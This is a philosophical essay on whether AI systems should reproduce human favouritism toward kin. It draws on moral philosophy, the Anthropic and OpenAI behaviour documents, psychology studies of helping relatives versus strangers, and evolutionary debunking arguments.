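In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), Robert Goodin gives another reason for an impartial society to want partial parents. He argues that special duties are mostly general duties that we assign to particular people because this gets the work done better. If everyone on a beach swims out to a drowning man, they get in each other's way, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. Hospital patients do better with their own doctors than if every doctor divided his time equally among all of them. Likewise, every child needs care, and Ruth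 is responsible for one particular child.

On this account, a duty returns to everyone else if the person assigned to it fails or if nobody was assigned it. Goodin applies this to refugees, who have no state to protect them. The account answers the complaint that partiality abandons people who have nobody to favour them. It is less convincing about parenthood. If an efficient agency could place Ruth's daughter with someone slightly better at raising her, Goodin's reasoning would seem to recommend the transfer, after allowing for the distress it caused. Most parents would say the agency had misunderstood what they owe their children.

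Knowledge is one reason for assigning responsibilities this way. Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, argues that people should act on what is likely to turn out well, and that they can better predict the effects of their actions in small, familiar groups. He compares this to policing a football crowd, where officers may do more good by each watching one section than by roaming the stadium. Suppose Ruth has a 90% chance of giving her daughter a benefit of 10, and a 50% chance of giving a stranger a benefit of 15. The expected benefits are 9 and 7.5, so she should help her daughter. If her chance of helping the stranger were also 90%, the expected benefit would be 13.5, and she should help the stranger instead.

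Michael Smith raises a difficulty for Jackson's argument in *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (2009). A man named Bloggs has $100 to give to either his child or a stranger. He believes that the stranger would benefit slightly more and that the consequences are otherwise the same, but he gives it to his child. Most people would see nothing wrong with this, but Jackson's argument can't justify it, because Bloggs isn't short of information. The argument explains why an impartial person would often act like a partial one, but not why it is permissible for Bloggs to favour his child.

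Jackson's reason for favouring one's own is weaker for well-informed machines, but Goodin's reason for assigning duties still applies. A hundred rescue drones with perfect maps could still all fly to the same swimmer, so their designers should give each drone a sector. Each drone would then have special duties without kin bias, since there would be no reason to base the sectors on family ties.

### Kidneys, cars and personal assistants

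A system that allocates kidneys is the clearest example of a machine in a public role. A woman may give one of her own kidneys to her brother, but a surgeon who runs a waiting list may not move a sibling up it. A system that does the surgeon's job should be just as impartial, and it should not learn from relatives' judgements about a patient's case.

In *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values*, Rachel Freedman and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health. They used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the choices into weights, then used the weights to break ties between equally large sets of transplants. The participants had no relatives among the patients, so they couldn't express kin bias, but they might still have been partial in other ways. For example, participants who hardly drink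 might have favoured patients who hardly drink.

A self-driving car is harder to classify, because it belongs to one person and can kill others. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of 1,928 Americans. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, approval averaged 23%. People still thought it moral for the car to minimise deaths when they imagined riding in it with a relative, but they preferred a car for themselves that protected its passengers. They were also less willing to buy a self-driving car if the government required such sacrifices. Their median likelihood of buying one was 21 out of 100 with the requirement and 59 without it.

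This is a less hopeful result than the public-giving example, where partial donors vote for the impartial scheme. People who cared only about themselves might still have reason to support a law that minimised deaths. Somebody with an equal chance of being any of the eleven people in the accident has a 10 in 11 chance of dying if the car protects its passenger, and a 1 in 11 chance if it doesn't. But a person choosing a car naturally imagines being the passenger, and somebody who drives everywhere has less to gain from protecting pedestrians.

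The law could also cause deaths by discouraging people from buying self-driving cars. Suppose these cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and ten accidents a year would require a choice between one passenger and ten pedestrians. Sacrificing the passengers would save a net 9 lives each time, or 90 in total. If the law reduced the number of self-driving cars by a tenth, and the lives they saved fell in proportion, 100 more people would die in ordinary crashes. An impartial regulator might therefore let cars protect their passengers without valuing passengers' lives more than pedestrians'.

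Cottingham's test suggests that Ruth may choose the car's route and how gently it brakes, while a public rule should settle what it does in a collision. If she could tell the car to count her daughter's life three times, she would be sacrificing pedestrians' lives, which are not hers to give up. The public rule need not be based only on counting lives. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving said in 2017 that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who have no part in them. Under that principle, a pedestrian on the pavement has a claim not to be sacrificed, even to save a full car.

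Personal assistants should mostly follow the standards for private persons, not those for institutions. When Ruth asks for help with her daughter's school application, the assistant is spending her time and money, so she shouldn't have to show that no other child needs the help more.

### Whether a machine has anyone to favour

The usual defences of partiality start from a person's own projects and relationships. As far as anyone knows, an assistant has no projects or family of its own, so these arguments give it no reason to favour particular people.

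Hooker's more practical points don't carry over well to machines either. He says partiality is so deep in human nature that each new generation would have to suppress it again, with great effort, unless genetic engineering removed it. Engineers can retrain a machine and copy the result. Hooker also argues that partiality makes valuable relationships possible. This is true of Ruth and her daughter, but it gives the assistant a reason to help them only because their relationship matters to them.

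The assistant can still have a special obligation to Ruth, as a lawyer can to a client he has never met. Its partiality comes from hers, so it should go no further than hers may. If it would be wrong for Ruth to forge a reference for her daughter, it would also be wrong for her to have the assistant do it. Nagel makes the same point about human roles. He argues that signing a contract with the Mafia doesn't give someone a duty to kill gamblers, and that parents can't validly commit to serving their own children in complete disregard of everyone else.

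Borrowed partiality usually differs from a lawyer's in that the same company may supply assistants to Ruth, Ines and ten million other parents. Each copy has a private role, but the company's decision about how they all behave is more like legislation. Barry's standard seems right for that decision. Parents could reasonably accept assistants that each serve their own user, just as people accept courts in which both sides have lawyers. It is harder to expect this of parents who can't afford an assistant and keep losing places to those who can.

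### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document on how their models should behave, and both resemble this picture of a role with limits. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models distinguishes between the people Claude acts for and the people whose interests it should consider. Claude acts for Anthropic, for the businesses that build products with it, and for users. If it negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate toward the other party but not represent that party's interests. The constitution also compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, because Claude serves people on all sides of moral and political disagreements.

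These comparisons conflict, because a negotiator takes a side, which a judge must not do. The best reading is that Claude should be impartial about whom it serves and how it treats political views, but partial in carrying out a particular user's task.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own rules above developers' instructions and developers' instructions above users'. This ranking determines whose instructions prevail in a conflict, not whose welfare counts for more. Under the Spec, the assistant should pursue only the goals its instructions imply and should not take it upon itself to enforce morality. It should also treat individuals and groups consistently, for example when someone asks it to assess several people. A model following these rules wouldn't redirect Ruth's savings to famine relief just because it agreed with Singer,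 but it could help her do so if she asked.

Neither document specifies how much a user's gain should count against a stranger's loss. Both rule out serious harm to others but leave smaller conflicts, including many everyday questions about partiality, to the model's judgement. The documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which is weak evidence of how the models actually behave.

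### Impartial within what boundary?

An institution can be impartial toward everyone it serves while ignoring everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Amartya Sen's distinction between closed impartiality, which stays within a fixed group, and open impartiality, which also takes account of outsiders' views. A national kidney registry may treat all its patients equally but do nothing for a patient across the border. Hooker contrasts the head of the UN's food programme, who must consider everyone's welfare, with county officials, who must consider their constituents'. Telling a machine to be impartial because it has a public role therefore doesn't specify whose interests it should consider.

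Partiality in private life needs limits too. Susan Moller Okin criticised Rawls for largely exempting the family from justice, although families can contain violence, neglect and very unequal shares of work and money. An assistant that served "the family" by obeying whoever paid for it could help a father spend his daughter's education fund on his son. Being allowed to favour his children over other people's does not entitle him to favour one of them over another.

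### A child in a queue

Suppose Ruth's daughter is waiting for an appointment at a children's clinic, and Ruth asks her assistant to move the girl up the queue. The assistant can check that the clinic has recorded her symptoms correctly, ask the clinic to report any cancellations, and find another clinic with a shorter waiting list. It should not exaggerate the symptoms, because the clinic ranks children by need and a false report would take an appointment from a sicker child.

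Now suppose the assistant checks for cancellations every second, all night. This breaks no rule and involves no lie, but if every parent's assistant did it, no child would gain on average and the clinic's website might fail. If only some parents had assistants, their children would be seen sooner and the rest later. Parents could reasonably reject a rule that permitted this, so the assistant should check about as often as a conscientious parent could, and the clinic should offer cancellations to the next child in order of need. Fixing the queue would be better than relying on every company to limit its assistant.

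If Ruth works at the clinic and has connected the assistant to its booking system, the answer changes again. Her request and her love for her daughter are the same, but she is now asking the assistant to use something she controls on the clinic's behalf. It should refuse to move the girl up, but could still help Ruth apply like any other parent. The assistant has to recognise whose resources each action uses, including when one user has two roles, so a designer can't just label it "personal". Engineers could add information about whose resources are used to the prompts that raters see.

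The case is hardest when the queue itself is unjust and the girl may die waiting. Sládeček discusses a similar case from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, in which a man called Heinz can't afford a drug that would save his wife. The pharmacist charges ten times its market value and refuses half the price, so Heinz steals it. Kohlberg thought the theft was justified. Barry replied that second-order impartiality is a standard for judging institutions, and that the injustice lies in a society that lets people die because they are poor. Sládeček finds this too detached from Heinz's situation. He thinks a court can punish the theft but recognise Heinz's duty to his wife with a lenient sentence.

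That compromise works for Heinz partly because he can confess and accept his punishment. An assistant that falsified records for Ruth could not answer for it in the same way, and if it made an exception for her, it would presumably do so for every desperate parent who asked. It should instead help her try every honest way to get urgent treatment, including going to an emergency department, filing an appeal and calling a doctor who can override the queue. If Ruth then decides to lie to the clinic, a court might reasonably forgive her.

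## Do people regard favouring kin as right, or only as what they do?

Someone can forgive Ruth for lying to the clinic without thinking she was right to lie. People might see kin favouritism in general that way, as something they do and excuse in each other but wouldn't defend. If so, a designer who trains it out of a machine is applying people's own standards, whereas if people think favouring relatives is right, he is replacing their standards with his.

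People's conduct can't show whether they regard favouring kin as right, since they sometimes regret what they do. Psychologists get better evidence by asking people to judge someone else's choice in a story, where they have nothing to gain. Some, including Tassy and colleagues, also ask people both what is right and what they would do themselves. A large gap between the two answers may mean that people favour kin without thinking it right.

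### Helping a cousin, helping a stranger

McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, ran five online studies of American adults. In one of their stories, John sees someone moving into a flat down the hall and helps her carry her furniture. She is a stranger in some versions and a cousin he hasn't seen or spoken to in years in others. In further versions, both women are moving in and John helps one instead of the other. The researchers made the relatives distant and out of touch so that the helper would not owe them anything for past kindness. Any difference in the ratings should then come from the family tie.

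In Study 1, 209 participants each read eight stories of this kind and rated how morally good the helper was as a person, from 1 to 7. When only one person needed help, they rated someone who helped a stranger slightly higher (6.27) than someone who helped a relative (6.07). When the helper had to choose between the two, they rated someone who helped the relative higher (5.35) than someone who helped the stranger (4.91). Ratings of trustworthiness followed the same pattern, which appeared again in Study 2 with 193 new participants.

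Studies 3 and 4, with 304 and 305 participants, added stories in which John stays in his flat and plays video games. Participants thought worse of him when the woman he ignored was his cousin. They still thought much better of someone who helped a stranger instead of a relative than of someone who ignored a relative and helped no one. The table gives the average moral goodness ratings, with the stranger's figure first in each pair.

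| Study and scale | Only one person needs help | Agent chooses between two | Agent helps nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1 to 7) | 6.27 / 6.07 | 4.91 / 5.35 | |
| 2 (1 to 5) | 4.24 / 4.02 | 3.07 / 3.38 | |
| 3 (1 to 5) | 4.24 / 4.14 | 3.02 / 3.45 | 2.21 / 2.06 |
| 4 (1 to 9) | 7.73 / 7.63 | 5.80 / 6.35 | 4.80 / 4.28 |
| 5, private life (1 to 7) | 6.22 / 6.05 | 4.56 / 5.33 | 3.81 / 3.34 |
| 5, impartial role (1 to 7) | 6.05 / 5.75 | 4.65 / 4.30 | 3.32 / 3.33 |

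The extra credit for helping a lone stranger is the least consistent result. In Studies 3 and 4 and the private half of Study 5, it was too small to distinguish from chance, although it reappeared when the researchers pooled all the studies. The preference for choosing kin appeared every time the story was about private life.

Participants endorsed kin favouritism, but only mildly. In Study 1, even the man who helped the stranger and left his cousin to carry her own sofa was rated 4.91, on the good side of 4, which means "neither bad nor good". Most participants seem to have thought that putting the cousin first was better, but not that the alternative was bad. A machine that learned from their judgements that people must always put family first would be overstating what they believed.

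### Duty or habit?

The most direct evidence that people regard favouring kin as more than a habit comes from Studies 4 and 5, which also asked how far the helper had violated or fulfilled an obligation. On Study 4's nine-point scale, choosing the relative scored 6.27 and choosing the stranger 5.20. These obligation ratings helped to predict the moral ratings even after the researchers allowed for what participants thought people typically do, and they accounted for more of the variation than those expectations did. Allowing for expectations matters because most people help their relatives, so a man who passes over his cousin may seem odd, and people often mistake odd behaviour for bad behaviour.

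McManus, Mason and Young set out to fix two faults in this measure in *Re-examining the role of family relationships in structuring perceived helping obligations*. It isn't clear what it means to fulfil an obligation "somewhat", and participants answered after learning what the helper had done, so their opinion of him could have affected their view of his duties. In the new experiments, participants rated the strength of the obligation from 0 to 100 before they learned what happened.

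In one story from the first experiment, which had 611 participants, an injured woman on crutches boards a crowded train and Bella could give up her seat. Across stories like this one, where only one person needed help, one group rated the obligation to help at 28 for a stranger and 45 for an estranged sibling. A second group's ratings were 23 for a stranger and 41 for a cousin, and a third's were 43 for a cousin and 50 for a sibling. When two people needed help, participants thought less of a helper who chose the more distant one. They rated the helper's moral character at 59 for choosing a stranger over a sibling and 69 for the reverse, and at 60 for choosing a cousin over a sibling and 68 for the reverse.

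When the helper had a choice, participants who saw a bigger difference in obligation also tended to see a bigger difference in character, though the correlations were modest (0.18 to 0.39). When only one person needed help, the two were not correlated. Obligation therefore helps explain why people think less of someone who passes over a relative, but not why they give extra credit for helping a lone stranger.

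A second experiment, with 699 participants, compared cousins with siblings and also varied whether the relatives were estranged or like best friends. Friendship raised the obligation participants assigned from 44 to 71 for cousins and from 52 to 75 for siblings. Friendship therefore added 23 to 26 points, whereas being a sibling instead of a cousin added only 5 to 8. Participants' estimates of how closely related two people were did not consistently predict the obligations they assigned. Their guesses about emotional closeness and past help were better predictors.

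These results fit the view of philosophers who base partiality on the relationship, since a shared history matters so much. But an estranged sister on the train still had a stronger claim than a stranger, so most people seem to give the family tie itself some weight. A machine would have to store both friendship and degrees of kinship to capture what people care about, and kinship alone would miss most of it.

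Even a list of relationships with one weight for each would be too simple. Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, asked 423 Americans what people in 20 kinds of relationship should provide for each other. Romantic partners averaged 92 for care, where 0 is neutral, while housemates averaged 25 and a boss and employee 8. But housemates averaged 87 for reciprocity. These expectations predicted how wrong another 1,320 Americans found various actions within particular relationships better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did. The formula in which a relationship multiplies the strength of a reason by k would therefore need a separate k for each kind of help, since a housemate may have a strong claim to your share of the rent but only a weak claim to your company when ill.

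### What people think of the impartial helper

Another explanation for the low ratings of people who pass over their relatives is that they seem cold. *In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love* (Hughes, 2017) reports four studies using everyday and life-or-death scenarios. In the first three, participants rated an impartial actor as less morally good than a partial one, and the impartial action as less moral. The effect came from what they inferred about the actor's capacity for empathy and compassion. In the fourth, participants could accept breaching a relationship obligation as moral if the justification was strong enough.

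If Ruth swims past her daughter toward two strangers, onlookers learn something disturbing about Ruth. A rescue drone has no daughter to love, so part of what people dislike about human impartiality may not apply to an impartial machine at all. A designer who copied people's ratings of human helpers into a drone could be preserving a judgement about character that makes no sense for a drone. The duty explanation applies more easily to machines, at least to an assistant that acts on Ruth's behalf, because she still has the duty.

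According to McManus, Mason and Young, *The costs of being consequentialist* and the Hughes studies found that participants thought less of people who helped a larger number of strangers instead of a relative, or who merely said that doing so was right. Law, Campbell and Gaesser found a similar pattern when the choice was between a few friends and a larger number of distant people, such as people in another country. So the attitude isn't limited to relatives, and an assistant might lose some of its users' trust merely by recommending impartial choices.

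### When the job calls for impartiality

People who approve of favouring a cousin when helping with furniture may still disapprove of favouring one at work. Study 5 of *What We Owe to Family* tested this on 388 participants. About half read stories like John's. The rest read about people such as Debbie, a professor. Two students, a stranger and her cousin's daughter, each ask to meet her on their only day off to talk about graduate school. These participants preferred the professor who met the stranger (4.65) to the one who met her relative (4.30), and thought she had fulfilled her obligations better.

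This is good evidence that ordinary morality, like philosophy, expects people to be impartial in official roles but lets them be partial in private life. A university scheduling system designed to ignore family ties would follow these participants' standards, even though they would let the professor help her cousin move house. They were suspicious even when nobody lost out. When only one student wrote to Debbie, participants rated her 6.05 for meeting a stranger and 5.75 for meeting her relative.

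*Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals* gives some reason to doubt the division between what people judge right and what they would do. In its main experiment, 431 students at a Californian university imagined working in an emergency department after a mass shooting. Two patients had equally severe wounds, but the staff could treat only one immediately, and the other would probably die. The hospital had no rule for this situation. Participants rated from 0 to 5 how morally deserving each patient was of being treated first, and then how likely they would be to choose each one.

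| | Deserves treatment first | Participant would choose |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's teenage daughter | 4.35 | 4.48 |
| Teenage girl, a stranger | 3.55 | 2.50 |
| Participant's teenage cousin | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| Teenage girl, a stranger | 3.63 | 2.66 |

Participants said that their own relatives deserved more, in a setting that plainly calls for impartiality. They expected to favour relatives even more strongly when choosing. The gap between the daughter and the stranger was 0.80 in ratings of what each deserved and more than twice that, 1.98, in expected choices.

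The researchers then lowered the stakes. Participants imagined being a nurse when two patients with a moderate risk of falling both called for help to reach the bathroom. They rated a cousin and a stranger as about equally deserving (4.09 and 3.91, a difference that could be chance), but were still more likely to help the cousin (3.88 against 3.13). This gap doesn't show that participants saw favouring the cousin as a weakness. They had rated how deserving the patients were, and someone can think that two patients deserve help equally and also that a nurse may go to her own cousin first. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they thought this was permissible.

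The hospital study differs from Debbie's in several ways that could explain why their results seem to conflict. The professor's students risked missing a meeting, while the patients risked dying. Participants judged the professor's choice as observers but imagined making the hospital choice themselves. The patients also had equal medical priority, so choosing the daughter broke no triage rule. People who use kinship to break a tie might still refuse to move a relative ahead of someone sicker. Neither study tests whether they would, although the children's clinic case depends on it.

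The hospital study recommends random selection for such ties, which is consistent with Taurek's view. But its participants rated their likelihood of flipping a coin between a cousin and a stranger in the emergency department at only 1.90 out of 5.

### A brother's crime

Loyalty to family can also conflict with a duty to the public. In three experiments by Lee and Holyoak (2020), described in the Psychonomic Society's *Am I my brother's keeper*, participants imagined that either their brother or a stranger had apparently broken the law. They said whether he had really done it, how unethical his behaviour was, whether they would report him to a police officer, and how hard that decision was.

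The evidence from the first experiment was ambiguous because participants thought a brother was less likely to be guilty than a stranger and judged his behaviour to be less unethical. The second experiment gave clear evidence, as participants judged a brother's behaviour to be just as unethical as a stranger's but were still less willing to report him. The third experiment replicated both results.

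Bias about a brother's guilt and reluctance to report him are different kinds of partiality and deserve different treatment. Few people would defend the principle that a man is less likely to have committed a crime because he is their brother. A designer who removes that bias from a machine's judgements of fact is correcting what most participants would presumably recognise as an error. The reluctance to report is different because it persists even when people know all the facts. Lee and Holyoak group family obligations with "protected values", which people resist trading off against other values. A participant might defend the reluctance on those grounds, or might be ashamed of it. Participants were asked whether they would report their brother, but not whether it would be right to stay silent.

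*Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals* describes an earlier experiment by Kurzban, DeScioli and Fein that asked participants both what they would do and how wrong it would be. Participants said they would be more willing to kill one brother to save five other brothers than to kill one stranger to save five strangers, yet they rated the two killings as equally wrong. This is the strongest sign that people don't regard some of their partiality as right. A machine that learned its norms from what participants said they would do would treat saving brothers as a better excuse for killing than they thought it was.

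### Impartial concern and willingness to do harm

To find out who endorses partiality, researchers need to measure how impartial people are in principle. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues that trolley problems are the wrong measure, though many researchers once used them and called the willingness to kill one person to save five "utilitarian". A utilitarian rejects the rule against killing the one because she wants to do the most good for everyone, counting a stranger's welfare equally with a friend's. Someone else may reject the rule because he has little regard for the victim, and an egoist would reject it whenever it got in his way. Ordinary people are also more willing to kill the one when doing so would save their own lives as well, so their willingness is not good evidence of impartiality.

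Someone who kills one person to save five, out of real concern for the five, need not be a utilitarian. As Kahane points out, ordinary morality also holds that saving more lives is better than saving fewer, and that an emergency can justify breaking a rule. It also permits a good deal of favouritism. A parent can consistently think that a bystander should divert the trolley and that she should save her own child.

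In 2018 Kahane and colleagues published the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that measures impartial beneficence and instrumental harm separately. The first part includes whether people should care equally about everyone on the planet, and the second includes whether it is right to harm an innocent person to help several others. Someone who gives away most of her income and would never hurt anyone scores high on the first part and low on the second, but averaging the two would give her the same score as someone who gives nothing and would readily sacrifice others. If the designer of a value-learning system wanted more impartial raters and chose them by their answers to trolley problems, she might recruit people who are comfortable with killing but no more impartial than anyone else.

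Selecting raters by impartial beneficence alone avoids that danger, but it may not produce the raters he wants. In the first experiment by McManus, Mason and Young, participants who scored high on impartial beneficence saw stronger obligations to strangers, and often to relatives too. Among those who judged choices between strangers and cousins, the score correlated at 0.42 with obligations to strangers and 0.46 with obligations to cousins. Higher scores did not consistently go with a smaller gap between the two obligations. High scorers seemed to think that people owe more to everyone, but not necessarily that they owe everyone equally. This may be because the questionnaire asks about sacrifice as well as equality, for instance whether one must give up a leg to save another person's life.

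A separate questionnaire on family values tracked partiality better. In choice stories that involved strangers, participants who endorsed those values more strongly saw a larger gap between what people owe relatives and what they owe strangers (correlations of about 0.3). A designer who wanted less partial ratings would do better to recruit people who care less about family loyalty.

### Beyond American adults

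Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, whose people may be unusually well disposed to strangers. *What We Owe to Family* warns that people might see helping a stranger as a waste where resources are scarce. It also predicts that people in cultures which put relationships above justice would prefer helping kin more strongly in private life, and would show less preference for the stranger in roles like Debbie's.

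Some evidence suggests that partial norms exist elsewhere. Hao, Liu and Li (2015), in *Latent Fairness in Adults' Relationship-Based Moral Judgments*, gave 65 students in China a version of the trolley problem in which a rolling ball would badly hurt five people unless the student diverted it toward one. The students said what they *should* do if that one person was a stranger, and then if the person was a relative, a best friend or somebody else. Of the 28 who answered differently for a relative and a stranger, 27 said they should divert the ball toward the stranger but not toward the relative. When the only way to stop the ball was to push someone off a footbridge, all 18 students who answered differently said they should push the stranger but not the relative.

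The word "should" makes these answers better evidence of a norm than answers to "would you", although some students may have ignored the distinction. The answers are further evidence that the norm covers more than kin, because every student gave the same answer for a best friend as for a relative in the footbridge version, and all but two did in the other version.

*Does it matter who harmed whom* (McKee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) surveyed a much wider sample of 6,354 people in Brazil, China, Korea, Romania, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants rated from 1 to 100 how wrong it was for one person to hurt another, when each was either a stranger or someone from the participant's own circle, such as a family member. When the culprit was a stranger and closeness was held equal, participants rated physically hurting someone from their own circle about 6 points worse than hurting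 another stranger.

But when participants felt equally close to both people, they judged an insider about 3 points more harshly for causing emotional pain to a stranger than for causing it to another insider. Loyalty alone would predict the opposite. The reaction resembles a parent's embarrassment when their child is rude to a guest.

Ratings varied far more between countries than between relationships. Average ratings of physical harm were about 16 points lower in China than in Brazil. However, the statistical model assumed that relationships had the same effect everywhere, so it can show that people in some countries judge harm more severely, but not whether partiality varies by country. The study also concerned harm, and people who would never forgive an attack on their cousin might still think she has no special claim on their time.

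The pattern starts early in life. Olson and Spelke found that young children direct others to give more to family than to strangers. In work by Marshall, Wynn and Bloom, which McManus, Mason and Young summarise, participants thought people who helped strangers were nicer than people who helped friends, but thought it less mean not to help a stranger than not to help a friend. Much the same combination of extra praise and weaker duty appears with cousins. The norm may still be learned, since children see their parents favouring relatives every day. It is also hard to tell whether a young child is reporting what people ought to do or only what they usually do.

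### What a learner would infer from each question

A reward model that gave "help the stranger" and "help the cousin" one fixed score each could not reproduce even the results of Study 1. Helping the stranger should score higher than helping the cousin when only one person needs help, but lower when both do, so the score has to depend on who went without help.

A simple formula captures the pattern. Let oᵢ be the strength of the helper's obligation to person i. Suppose that helping earns credit H, that the credit is a little smaller when the helper owed the help anyway, and that leaving someone without help carries a penalty:

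Helping i when nobody else needs help: H − a × oᵢ

Helping i and leaving j without help: H − a × oᵢ − b × oⱼ

In Study 1, helping a lone stranger scored 0.20 higher than helping a lone cousin, but choosing the cousin over the stranger scored 0.44 higher than the reverse. If the obligation to the cousin is stronger, the 0.20 is the credit lost by helping someone to whom more is owed, and the 0.44 is the extra penalty for neglecting the cousin minus that lost credit. The extra penalty is therefore 0.64, so the penalty for neglecting somebody rises with obligation about three times as fast as the credit for helping falls.

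The formula also predicts how much worse people will judge ignoring a cousin than ignoring a stranger when the agent helps nobody. For Study 4 it predicts a gap of about 0.65, and the actual gap was 0.52. For the private half of Study 5 it predicts about 0.94, twice the actual 0.47. It predicts the directions correctly but the sizes only roughly. It also doesn't fit the case of Debbie, whom participants rated lower for helping a relative even when no other student was waiting.

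A system without such a structure would draw quite different conclusions from different questions:

| The designer asks | The learner would infer |
|---|---|
| How good is someone who helps the only person in need? | Strangers matter slightly more than relatives |
| How good is someone who helps one of two people? | Relatives come first at home, and strangers do at work |
| How strong is the obligation to help? | Friendship creates more duty than a closer blood tie |
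| Who deserves to be helped first? | Relatives do when lives are at stake, but hardly at all when they are not |
| Whom would you help? | Relatives, by a wide margin, even at work |

The second question is the best guide to partial norms, provided that the story makes the helper's role clear. The last question helps predict what Ruth will do, but a designer who used it to decide what a machine should recommend would build in some partiality that people may not endorse. The designer should also offer answers such as "she may" and "she must", because a score of 4.91 could come from raters who thought John was free to help either neighbour, or from averaging raters who thought he did wrong with others who admired him.

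Raters disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. In Study 1, the preference for choosing kin was 0.38 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of someone who picked the relative would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of someone who picked the stranger only about 61% of the time. For the professor, the corresponding figure in favour of the stranger is about 58%. Training toward the higher score could still turn either slight majority into a firm rule.

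The stories are also very different from the ferry case. Participants in these studies judged help without having to give any, and they may have rated helpers as they thought a decent person would. The relatives in *What We Owe to Family* were mostly cousins or more distant kin, and the favours were small. The paper predicts stronger effects for closer relatives, which is plausible, but a designer can't use the figures for John and his neighbour to work out how many strangers' lives should outweigh a daughter's.

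Most participants were online workers or students. Some paid little attention, and Study 2 excluded 43 people for failing simple memory questions about the stories. Companies often hire online workers to rate their models' answers, so these samples may resemble those raters more than they resemble the people the models will affect.

A more direct test would be to show people that they had favoured a cousin and ask whether they stood by it. Participants who wanted to take back their answers would be giving a designer permission to correct those answers. The furniture and hospital studies recorded only people's first answers.

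## Does the evolutionary origin of kin favouritism discredit it?

If a person favours a cousin and stands by the choice after thinking it over, a designer seems to have good reason to preserve that judgement. Some who defend correcting such judgements object that natural selection would have led people to approve of favouring relatives whether or not it is right, so even considered and unanimous approval of the choice is no evidence that it was right.

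### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a gene that makes its carriers help others can spread, even though helping costs them something. Under what biologists now call Hamilton's rule, it can spread when

r × B > C

Here C is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, B is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the recipient carries the same gene by descent. Relatedness is 1/2 for a child or full sibling, 1/8 for a first cousin and about 0 for a stranger.

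Suppose a woman who shares her food in a famine has one fewer child as a result, and whoever receives the food has three more. If she feeds her sister, r × B is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one child she loses, so a gene for sharing with sisters can spread. If she feeds a cousin, r × B is only 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, so a gene for sharing with cousins under these conditions will tend to die out. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would not lay down his life for a brother, but would for two brothers or eight cousins. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, point out that his genes would only break even at those numbers. They would gain if he saved three brothers or nine cousins.

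The rule helps explain why parents make large sacrifices for their children and why people usually do less for more distant kin. But it is a poor summary of what people believe. The rule alone would put Ruth's daughter ahead of any number of strangers, because it multiplies any benefit to strangers by zero. Asma might accept that, but most people think strangers have some claim on them.

The rule also leaves out friendship and adoption. Friends are usually unrelated, and biologists explain some of their mutual help by reciprocal altruism, in which animals help those likely to help them later. That does not explain why people nurse a dying friend. Adoptive parents have no genetic stake in their children, but many would rescue them before strangers. People cannot detect relatedness directly, so kin favouritism evolved to depend on cues such as having cared for a baby since it was small, and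 an adopted baby provides the same cues.

The rule also doesn't fully explain partial norms. Ruth's genes may gain when she saves her daughter, but Ines may sincerely approve even though her own genes don't gain. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, allows for this by treating the influence of selection as indirect. She thinks our ancestors inherited basic tendencies, like a chimpanzee's sense that a threat to its offspring calls for protection, and that these tendencies later shaped the judgements people put into words. Culture and reflection also shaped those judgements.

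### From the origin of a belief to doubts about it

An evolutionary debunking argument uses the origin of a belief to challenge people's justification for holding it. Applied to kin, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection favoured ancestors who were inclined to help their kin, and this largely explains why people now believe that they owe more to kin.
2. Selection would have done this whether or not people really owe more to kin.
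3. If a process would have produced a belief whether or not it was true, the fact that people hold the belief is no evidence that it is true.
4. Therefore the widespread belief that we owe more to kin is no evidence that we do.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate the third premise with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You no longer have any justification for the belief, but you should not conclude that it is false. (One baobab species does grow wild in Australia.)

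If the evolutionary debunking argument is sound, the people who rate a machine's answers all favour kin because evolution gave them that belief, and it would have done so whether or not the belief was true. A designer who hires ten thousand more raters will therefore measure the belief more precisely but learn nothing more about whether it is true.

The first premise is the easiest to weaken. In experiments by McManus, Mason and Young, friendship raised the obligations people assigned much more than closer kinship did, so Hamilton's rule explains only part of what people think they owe their families. Weakening the premise also weakens the conclusion. Suppose a designer gives a 50% probability to the claim that people owe more to kin, then observes that nearly everyone believes it. If everyone would have believed it whether or not it was true, the probability stays at 50%. But if reflection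 has removed some false beliefs, so that this one had a 90% chance of surviving if true and a 60% chance if false, the odds become 90 to 60 and the probability rises to 60%.

### Street's general version

Street extends the argument to nearly everything people value. She argues against realism, the view that some things are good or right independently of anyone's attitudes, including the attitudes people would have after reflection. She asks realists how those independent truths relate to the evolutionary pressures that shaped our judgements.

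If a realist says there is no relation, then relying on evolved judgements is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, since we would arrive only by luck. She thinks reflection does not solve the problem, because people can only test their value judgements against other value judgements, and the same pressures shaped them all.

The realist might instead say that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise moral truths, such as the truth that parents have special obligations to their children. Street thinks a simpler explanation is better. Parents who felt that their children's needs called for action left more descendants because they acted on that feeling, whether or not it was correct.

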